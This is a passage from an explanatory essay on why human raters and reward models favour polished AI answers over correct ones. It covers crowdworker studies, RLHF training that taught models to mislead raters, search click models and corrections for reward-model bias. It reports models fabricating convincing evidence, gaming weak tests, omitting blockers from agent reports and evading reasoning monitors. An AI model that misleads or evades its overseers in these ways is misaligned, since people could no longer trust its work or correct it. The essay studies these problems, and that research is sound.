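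Marking down a short answer wasn't in itself a mistake, since the instructions listed level of detail among the things to consider. The crowdworkers may have noticed the errors but cared more about detail. Wu and Aji also had raters score accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, which should have revealed any errors that raters had noticed but given less weight than other qualities. Separate ratings made GPT-4's judgments of accuracy much better but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers' ratings. It is therefore more likely that the crowdworkers hadn't noticed the errors or hadn't looked for them.

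### Confident wording

An answer's tone can also hide its errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive in some cases, and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found. The instruction might also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

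The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone. By the researchers' labels, the cautious answers contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and claimed less.

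Answers in more complex language, with long words and technical terms, had fewer factual errors by the researchers' labels, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly varied with complexity. In lens model terms, the crowdworkers largely ignored this valid cue and gave too much weight to a misleading one.

The experiment's measure of truth is only as reliable as its labels, which came from people who knew what they were testing and could presumably notice the tone as well as anyone. Hosking and colleagues concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. They also left out answers that refused the request, because the cautious instruction had raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, but including those answers didn't change the conclusions much.

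Another part of the study suggests that a rater's general impression of an answer affects their judgment of its facts. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. The swap made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate. Although the crowdworkers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request, they reported more factual errors in these answers. Apparently, annoyance at the irrelevance made them see errors that weren't there. A good impression could plausibly have the opposite effect and lead raters to overlook factual errors.

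Even errors that people noticed had limited influence. A separate group gave 900 outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing the request lowered the score most, while factual errors marked by other crowdworkers lowered it much less. So an error may not affect a rating because nobody notices it, or because the rater notices it but cares more about something else.

### A model trained on approval

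The best-known experiment of this kind asks whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared raters' verdicts on a model before and after such training. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.)

They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a reading comprehension task, a rater saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answer, or *gold label*, came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. Each question originally had four options, and the researchers kept the correct one and the wrong one that had drawn the most votes.

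The second task was programming. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written solved a given problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had trained them all and dismissed people who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, and they paid raters more for correct verdicts. These raters were probably more careful than most visitors to an arena.

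Wen and colleagues used small models, with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human ratings for the programming task, so they imitated raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

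| | Reading, trained on verdicts | Reading, trained on arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy, before training | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Raters' accuracy, after training | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Wrong answers approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Change in approval of all answers, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

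Wen and colleagues report that false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading and 18.3 on programming. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong answers than before in both tasks. The models barely became more accurate.

It is possible to work out from these figures where the extra approvals went. Let *w* be the change in approvals of wrong answers and *c* the change in approvals of correct ones, both as a share of all answers. An extra approval of a wrong answer adds a mistake, and an extra approval of a correct answer removes one. If the model's own accuracy stays the same,

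$$\text{change in approval} = w + c \qquad\qquad \text{change in raters' errors} = w - c$$

On programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so *w* is about 14.4 and *c* is about zero. Nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. On reading with the first reward model, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so *w* is 10.8 and *c* is −4.8. Raters approved more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so more fluent arguments didn't merely make them lenient. After training on arena votes, *c* was slightly positive, at 1.0.

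Raters' comments help explain the change. Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, while raters often found the original's irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up figures, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The original model also sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Training made this less common.

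The trained model's programs were harder to read than the original model's, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater found its mistake because the code was clearly laid out.

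These programmers judged by more than appearance. They ran the code, spent more than nine minutes on the average program, and wrote slightly more tests after training than before. Passing a few tests takes more than looking right, but these tests were too easy to reveal the programs' faults. So even when raters do some checking, apparent quality can still be far from actual quality.

### How far the result reaches

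Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in each comparison, so the effect doesn't depend on a few gullible people. But each rate of false approval is based on roughly 100 questions. If each answer got one verdict, the margin of error for each rise is about 13 points. The rises are very probably real, but their size is uncertain.

Time pressure surely made the reading task harder. Most people need around a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, and the raters had three minutes, all of which they used. Even before training, they did only a little better than chance. With an hour each, they might have caught most of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time or the raters' skill, and they name the second as a limitation. They took the time limits from earlier studies. They also criticise the feedback companies rely on, because much of it comes from untrained,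 anonymous people who spend about a minute on it. Three minutes is generous by comparison, but arena voters mostly judge answers to their own questions and seldom have to verify a claim about a long story they haven't read.

A more serious objection is that the reading model may not have been able to become more accurate. The paper lists the question and the answer options as the model's input in training, but not the passage. If the list is complete, the model couldn't look up the answer, and arguing better was nearly the only way to earn more reward. A developer who supplied the passage might see accuracy rise along with approval. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this, since it also describes the model supporting a wrong answer with real fragments of the passage.

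That objection doesn't apply to programming, where the model had the full problem. But the programming reward contained no human judgments. Instead, the researchers built a rule with the weakness they had seen in raters, and the model exploited it. The rule imitated raters fairly well, since its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters. Passing the full set of tests correlated less well with the verdicts (0.49).

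Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and raters' false approvals rose much less. Raters often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, because the training hadn't rewarded good explanations. So the rise in false approvals is mostly due to rewarding what raters approve instead of what is correct, not to the training method itself.

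The rates shouldn't be applied to current models. A frontier model in late 2026 gets far fewer of these questions wrong than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Raters who approve two thirds of wrong answers do little damage if only one answer in a hundred is wrong. But the few remaining mistakes may be much harder to find than the ones Wen's raters missed.

### When the answer key is wrong

As models improve, their wrong answers also become harder to identify. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a specialist about a day or less. Each has an answer that a program can check, usually a number that would be very hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50.

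GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems. The experts found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, and GPT-6 Astra had been right in each of these cases, which made up most of its apparent mistakes.

Appearance had nothing to do with this, since the grading compared only final answers. But a faulty key can ruin an experiment on raters, and it does more harm the better the model is. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, the key is wrong for a share *e* of them, and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key. Then the share of "wrong" answers that are really right is

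$$\frac{a\,e}{(1-a) + a\,e}$$

Suppose an answer key is wrong for 4% of questions (an invented figure). If the model gets half the questions right, only about 4% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it gets 98% right, that share is about 66%. A rater who approved exactly the right answers would then appear to approve about two thirds of the wrong ones.

This problem hardly affects Wen's experiment. Those models made many real mistakes, and a faulty answer key would have inflated false approvals both before and after training, so it can't explain the rise. But anyone repeating the experiment with a current model would first have to check the key wherever a strong model disagrees with it.

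Such a check favors the model, because it catches only the errors that cost the model points. If the key and the model share a mistake, nobody looks again. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their experts used AI tools while solving the problems, which makes shared mistakes somewhat more likely. An expert who reads a persuasive derivation might also abandon a correct answer, much as Wen's raters did, though in physics the expert can at least redo the calculation.

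Some questions allow more than one answer. Two of the 50 problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers changed the key to accept the variants they had seen. Two careful graders could reasonably have disagreed about the same answer to those problems.

### Work that has no answer key

Most of what people ask of AI models has no single right answer to compare with. The research group Epoch AI tried to measure actual quality on such work by holding models to the standard it sets for its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which models did tasks such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and Epoch checked the results against a list of what it expects from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the items. Epoch would have rejected any of that work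 or sent it back for changes if a person had handed it in.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This would look like an interesting result to someone who read only the write-up, and they would have to check the experiment's setup to see the error.

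Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Hong and colleagues point out, benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. A model can therefore lead on them and still produce work that an employer would send back.

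The 17 points reflect one organisation's tasks and standards, and another employer might rank the two models differently. They also don't show that casual raters would have missed the difference, since Hong wasn't testing raters. But researchers could use the graded work to test this by showing the same outputs to people who have only a few minutes, asking which they prefer, and comparing their choices with Epoch's grades. The test would cover current models and open-ended tasks, and it would count a preference as a mistake only where people who know the job had already judged the preferred work to be worse.

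## How does a rater's position differ from a searcher's?

Searchers, arena voters and paid raters all tend to judge quickly, but under different conditions, some of which favour the rater. The table describes the usual case.

| | Searcher | Arena voter | Paid rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view | Captions, with each page a click away | Two whole answers | Two or more whole answers |
| Whose question | Their own | Their own | Somebody else's |
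| Reason to take care | A better page | Mostly curiosity | Pay, sometimes with quality checks |
| Instructions | None | Very few | Often detailed |
| Options | About ten, with the engine's best guess first | Two, from unnamed models | Usually two to four |
| What happens next | They read the page | They may use the answer, after voting | They start the next task |

### A preview or the answer itself

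A caption can help a searcher decide which page to open, or it can contain the answer itself. In *The Anatomy of Relevance*, Chuklin and de Rijke (2015) call the second kind of usefulness *snippet relevance* and say search engines should measure it separately from perceived relevance. For example, a caption that gives the height of Mont Blanc has high snippet relevance for someone who searched for it, so few people will click on it.

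Chuklin and de Rijke propose a separate sum for each source of value on a results page:

$$\text{value from pages} = \sum_k P(\text{click}_k)\,R_k \qquad\qquad \text{value from captions} = \sum_k P(\text{examined}_k)\,S_k$$

$R_k$ is the actual relevance of the page at rank *k*, and $S_k$ is the snippet relevance of its caption. $S_k$ counts whenever somebody looks at the caption, but $R_k$ counts only if they click on the page.

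An AI answer, like the caption about Mont Blanc, is the product rather than a preview, and people get its value by reading it. With AI answers, the gap found in search between perceived and actual relevance therefore nearly disappears for qualities such as clarity, which a searcher can't judge before opening the page, but it remains for truth.

Arkhipova and Grauer, in *Evaluating Mobile Web Search Performance by Taking Good Abandonment into Account*, extended Chapelle and Zhang's 2009 click model to include searchers whom a caption satisfies without a click. In their version, a searcher who looks at a result finds the answer in its caption with probability *b*. Otherwise they click with probability *a*, and the page then satisfies them with probability *s*. The result satisfies somebody who looks at it with probability

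$$b + (1-b) \times a \times s$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of people find the answer in the caption, another 10% click, and the page satisfies four fifths of those who click. The result satisfies 58% of people, but the 2009 model would put the figure at 8% because so few click.

Arkhipova and Grauer assumed that a caption satisfies people only if it contains a correct answer. This was convenient because judges had labelled the captions, but searchers and raters have no such labels and may be just as satisfied with a wrong answer.

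### Searches that end without a click

Researchers call it *good abandonment* when a searcher leaves the results page satisfied without clicking. Arkhipova and Grauer cite an estimate that this might explain over half of no-click searches on phones and 30% of those on desktop computers. These searchers are in nearly the same position as a rater, since they have read an answer and can accept it or look further.

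In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (2020), Wu, Sanderson and colleagues gave 30 people 20 questions each, such as what can cause a rash. Some people saw ten ordinary results. Others also saw a short passage at the top, which either answered the question or was on topic but unhelpful. With ordinary results alone, 1.7% of searches ended without a click. This rose to 14.2% with a helpful passage and 5.0% with an unhelpful one.

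The same 12 people saw the useful and useless passages, so they evidently noticed the difference, although the counts are small (17 and 6 searches out of 120). But the difference was easy to notice, because anyone who reads a passage can see whether it addresses the question. A passage that addresses the question but gets it wrong would be a much harder test, and closer to the one raters face.

People open far fewer pages in everyday life. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses March 2025 browsing data that 900 US adults agreed to share. The data included 68,879 searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. PPC Land's *ai search summaries reduce link clicks for google users* gives Pew's click rates: people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a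 summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

Even if all of those clicks were attempts to check the summary, people checked it in fewer than one visit in ten. Many searches are about things that hardly matter, so this isn't necessarily careless. Google also shows summaries more often for some kinds of query than for others, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference between 8% and 15%.

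In the laboratory, by contrast, people clicked on something in 86% of searches with a useful passage. Part of the difference arises because Wu and colleagues counted whole tasks, while Pew counted visits to a page. But Wu's participants were also paid, had a set question and had to write down the answer they found. These conditions are a lot like those of paid rating, while Google's ordinary users are more like arena voters. Paid raters may therefore check more than arena voters do, though the two datasets differ in too many other ways to establish this.

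### Whose question it is

Arena voters know what they meant by their question, so they can tell which answer suits their situation. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and then they are badly placed to notice that an answer is false. (Some visitors ask things they already know, to test the models.)

A paid rater has to guess what the searcher wanted, and may guess wrong, as Yahoo's editors arguably did with "adobe". But an employer can choose raters who know the subject. *Cheems* (2025) describes how a project to build Chinese reward models assigned questions to 29 professional annotators according to their expertise and past performance. If expertise is why scientists marked down unsupported citations and ordinary arena voters didn't, it may help a good deal.

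People's preferences aren't very stable even when they are judging only for themselves. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

Suppose a rater has one lasting preference in each pair and picks that answer with probability *q* each time. The two choices agree if the rater picks it both times or neither time:

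$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.8$$

On these assumptions, one choice in five is a slip. The sample was small, so the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Random slips make ratings noisier, but unlike a liking for polish that most raters share, they average out over many ratings because they don't favour any particular kind of answer.

### How long raters read, and whether they check

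Paid raters often take several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to a hard question. Marking the passages they liked and disliked as well added only 36 seconds, which suggests that they spent most of their time reading and deciding. The annotators in *Cheems* compared three answers at a time and completed about 40 sets in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes a set. But the lawyers who favoured longer answers took just under two minutes a pair.

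Seven minutes is long enough to read about 1,700 words once, but leaves no time to look anything up. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded where people looked as they read AI answers and found that they paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. People who had only one answer to read finished early and reread parts of it, while people with two had less time to reread.

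A long answer is therefore a little like a results page, where the top gets most of the attention. Raters are probably more likely to miss an error in the last paragraph than one in the first. They also tend to prefer longer answers. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study with 24 participants, found that the chosen answers had significantly more words than the rejected ones. So raters may often prefer the answer that contains the most text they haven't read closely.

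*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to follow annotators as they compared two answers. They re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they chose 38.4% of the time and the one they rejected 25.4%. Of those who re-read anything, 74.0% returned to their chosen answer last, which the paper interprets as a final confirmation before they submitted.

If raters re-read mainly to reassure themselves, they are unlikely to find mistakes. The figures can't establish that this is why they re-read, because a rater who goes back to the leading answer and finds a mistake will probably switch, and the answer then counts as rejected. Mouse movements are also a poor guide to reading when answers are short. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* found only a weak correlation between mouse and gaze for short answers, but a strong one for longer answers, where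 people have to scroll.

Some projects also let raters consult outside sources. The annotators in *Cheems* could use any tools to check facts, and those in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could use search engines and leading AI models. For questions with objective answers, a model labelled each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. With these labels, checking takes the rater almost no effort but depends on the model being right.

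Raters who are allowed to check may not do so, and piecework pay discourages it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that crowdworkers took 129 seconds on average to annotate a generated text, at a cost of about 50 cents per text. That is roughly $14 an hour if the worker gets all of it. Spending another three minutes per text looking things up would reduce this to less than $6 an hour. The annotators in *Cheems* worked standard hours, so they would have lost less by checking slowly. Arena voters aren't paid and can vote without reading either answer.

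### Instructions, and two answers instead of ten

The wording of a rater's instructions partly determines what the rating measures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people for their overall preference, which invites a quick reaction. In *Cheems*, annotators had to resolve disagreements using written guidelines rather than personal judgment. Guidelines can require raters to check facts, but it made little difference when Wu and Aji told crowdworkers to score accuracy separately.

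Raters can also mistake one task for another. Chuklin and de Rijke expected this problem with captions, where a rater might confuse "does this text answer the query?" with "would you click on it?" For the first question, they suggest calling the caption a short summary and not mentioning that people can click on it. A rater of AI answers could similarly confuse "which answer is better?" with "which answer looks like more work?", and asking for an overall preference doesn't help the rater distinguish the two.

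The order of the options distorts results less in rating than in search, because an arena can show each model on the left half the time. If voters favour the left side, that bias cancels out over many votes.

Seeing two full answers side by side can also help a rater catch mistakes. If one answer gives a tax deadline of 31 January and the other gives 31 March, at least one is wrong, and the rater knows what to look up. Captions are usually too short to contradict each other like this. But the comparison doesn't help if both answers contain the same mistake, or if only one gives a deadline.

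If all ten results look bad, a searcher can type a new query, but most raters can do no more than declare a tie or skip the pair. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, could leave a pair undecided, and the project then discarded it.

### Who finds out about a mistake?

A searcher who opens an irrelevant page usually finds out within a minute. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants spent an average of 35 seconds on each page they opened when there was no passage at the top. A disappointed searcher then goes back and tries something else, and click models use this as evidence that the page didn't satisfy the searcher.

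A rater who approves a bad answer usually leaves no trace of the mistake, because the vote looks like any other. An arena voter may discover the mistake only after voting, when the code crashes or the tax office replies. Votes late in a conversation are a partial exception, because the voter has had time to try the model out, and bold text did have less effect on votes in longer conversations.

This advantage of searchers is smaller than it seems. A searcher who opens a page can see whether it covers the subject, but not whether its claims are true. If they believe a false page, they stop searching, and the click model counts them as satisfied. Clicks are therefore better evidence of relevance than of truth, and a rater can mostly judge relevance from the answer anyway. Searchers and raters are about equally likely to leave a misleading record of what is true.

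### When the rater sees only a report

AI models increasingly work as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps, such as finding files, editing them and running programs. At the end, the agent typically writes a short report on what it did. A rater who reads only the report is in almost exactly the same position as a searcher looking at a caption, because both are judging something from a preview of it.

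In some ways the rater is worse off than the searcher. A search engine copies most snippets from the page by a fixed rule, but an agent writes its own report and can leave things out. A rater might also need hours to check an agent's files and logs, while a searcher needs only about half a minute to look over a page.

OpenAI has measured how often its models fail to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models, released in November 2026, made this omission more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that extra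 instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them.

Suppose somebody asks two agents to compare this year's sales with last year's, but last year's file is missing. One estimates the old figures and reports that sales rose by 8%, without mentioning the estimate. The other says it couldn't find the file and gives no comparison. A rater who sees only the reports may well prefer the first, because it gives the comparison requested. No sentence in it looks suspicious enough to check, and the rater has to think of the omission before looking for it, whereas a false claim can be compared with a source.

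OpenAI's tests show that models still leave things out of their reports as they improve. The tests didn't measure how people rated the reports, so they don't show that raters reward such omissions or that ratings caused them. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores on these tests mean developers are losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading and the challenge is growing.

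A rater could ask to see the agent's actions and written reasoning as well as its report. Mowshowitz thinks monitors who see the actions and reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, at least for now. But in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so the reasoning isn't a fully reliable record of the work either.

### How often must a rater notice the flaw?

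Raters don't have to catch every mistake for correct answers to win most of the time. As an illustration, suppose a polished wrong answer competes with a plain correct one. The rater detects the flaw with probability *d* and then picks the correct answer. Otherwise they go by appearance and pick the polished one with probability 0.7. The wrong answer wins with probability

$$0.7\,(1-d)$$

A polished but flawed answer wins with probability 0.7 if nobody notices the flaw, and with probability below one half once *d*, the chance that a rater notices it, exceeds about 0.29. More generally, if the polished answer wins with probability *p* when the flaw goes unnoticed, the threshold for *d* is $1 - \frac{1}{2p}$. If polish helps only as much as one standard deviation of bold text seemed to in the French arena (*p* = 0.526), the threshold is about 5%. Even if the polished answer always won when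 the flaw went unnoticed, it would lose more often than it won if raters noticed more than half of flaws.

We can roughly estimate *d* from Wu and Aji's ratings by using length as a stand-in for polish. When both answers were correct, their crowdworkers would have chosen the 100-word answer over the 50-word one about 67% of the time, and their experts 68%. Both groups would have chosen the longer answer less often when it contained mistakes, and dividing that lower percentage by the original one gives 1 − *d*.

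| Flaw in the longer answer | *d*, crowdworkers | *d*, experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Several minor factual errors | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Several major factual errors | 0.13 | 0.54 |

With *p* at 67% or 68%, the threshold is about 0.26. The crowdworkers were below it for every kind of flaw. The experts were well above it for major errors, barely above it for several minor errors, and far below it for a single minor error. These estimates are loose because the experts made few comparisons and a rater who noticed an error but forgave it counts as not having noticed, though forgiving a single minor error may have been right.

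The model also assumes that raters never see a flaw that isn't there. If they wrongly fault the correct answer one time in ten, and choose by appearance when both answers seem flawed, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.29 to about 0.35.

How detection varies between flaws also matters. Suppose raters notice 60% of the flaws of one kind and none of another, and both kinds are equally common. The average *d* is 0.3, just enough for correct answers to win more than half of comparisons overall. But wrong answers with the unnoticeable kind of flaw still win 70% of theirs. Someone who reads only an agent's report can't notice that it omits an obstacle, so for them the omission is a flaw of this kind.

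## What do reward models learn from ratings based on appearance?

During training, a reward model rather than a human rater scores most of a model's answers, and it can give surface features more weight than the raters did.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, with an added output that gives each answer a single score. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and the reward model can tell nothing else about the answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores that best fit these choices put the longer answer ahead by

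$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from Singhal and colleagues showing that raters chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

One cause is the way developers use the scores. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes several answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. If two answers differ only in length, the software keeps the longer one every time, although raters would have chosen it only 60% of the time. If half of a model's answers are long and all are otherwise equally good, software that selects one answer from four will keep a long one 94% of the time.

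Further training has a similar effect. Developers usually train for a high score while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

$\pi(y)$ is the probability of writing answer *y*, *r* is its score, and β is how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. A score gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5 when β is 1, by about 7.6 when β is 5, and by about 58 when β is 10. A model that gave long answers half the time before training would then give them 60%, 88% or 98% of the time.

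A reward model can also use length as a stand-in for completeness. If raters read carefully and choose the more complete answer, they will usually choose the longer one. Length is easier to measure than completeness, so a reward model can fit many of these choices by relying on length. It will then give high scores to padding, even though none of the raters liked padding.

### The same pairs, judged by models and people

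To test this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave the same pairs of answers to models and people. They tested five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. For each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, and ideally differed only in that feature. To add jargon, for example, GPT-4o turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

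Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The reward models disagreed with it in more than half of the evaluations on jargon and vagueness. Having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices.

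Some of the 39.4% is probably noise in the human judgments. If each person picks the better answer 65% of the time, a majority of three picks it only 72% of the time, so a perfect model would still conflict with the majority in 28% of cases. But this noise pulls a correlation towards zero and doesn't explain why the two averages have opposite signs.

Lists are an important exception to the averages. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. This suggests that raters like lists, and it is better evidence than the two-person test, in which neither rater showed a systematic preference for formatting.

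The researchers also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, but people in the experiment liked jargon less than this suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues think this may be because a feature stands out more when it is isolated. Jargon may also have accompanied expert knowledge in the original answers. If so, the reward model learned to reward jargon from choices that had favored the knowledge.

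### Why a model's bias doesn't reveal the raters' bias

The experiment shows that a reward model can favour jargon even if its raters did not. Some of the "choices" used in training don't come from a person comparing two answers. The four reward models learned from the Skywork collection, which combines several datasets. Wang and colleagues explain that in one of these datasets, *magpie_ultra*, a model trained to follow instructions wrote the preferred answers and a raw text predictor wrote the rejected ones. A reward model could therefore learn to prefer the first model's style without a rater being involved.

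A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Similar differences appeared across the ten models, and Christian and colleagues traced them to the original language models.

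If two reward models learned from identical ratings, the raters can't have caused a difference between them. Researchers have to study the raters themselves to find out what they like.

### Teaching a reward model to ignore a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with extra training examples. They found pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. They then trained the reward model further, with more pairs in which the answer with the feature was the rejected one. This reduced the model's disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and left its scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, almost unchanged.

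Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Conflicts rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, so training them against these features moved them further from people's preferences.

Adding ties to the training data might avoid this problem. If two answers differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter, recording them as equally good teaches the model to give that feature no weight. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that some ties correct a bias much more than others, and that choosing them well achieves a similar correction with fewer ties. But somebody has to decide that the feature has no value, and raters evidently think lists have some.

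Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that corrections for length can go too far. They had a small Llama model write correct answers to school maths questions, averaging 171 words, and wrong ones, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

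An older reward model preferred the correct answers much more often when they were long. But several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid a length bias, were more likely to prefer a short wrong answer when the correct one was long. If the small model introduced mistakes while expanding the answers, some of this drop in preference for the correct answers would be justified. A model trained on such scores could learn to leave out useful steps.

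Fein and colleagues corrected the bias inside the reward model. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, *h*. They averaged these lists for long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct answers, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction *p* that roughly represents length. They then removed it from every answer before the model calculated a score:

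$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This correction narrowed the gap between long and short answers, whether the models had favoured long or short ones, and it needs little labelled data and no retraining. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

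The same method reduced the penalty for admitting uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The method failed for sycophancy. Even on questions that the reward models could answer correctly, they favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them favor agreement less when the user was right. The unwanted feature overlaps with a useful one, because agreeing with a correct user is part of a good answer.

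### Changing the weight of each choice

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues changed how much each training pair counts, without altering the answers or the finished model. They used RM-Bench, a test that presents every correct and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the reward model's errors when appearance helps and when it misleads. They then calculated weights that should make the model rely less on appearance and retrained it from scratch.

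| Which answer has more detail or formatting? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The wrong one | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% |

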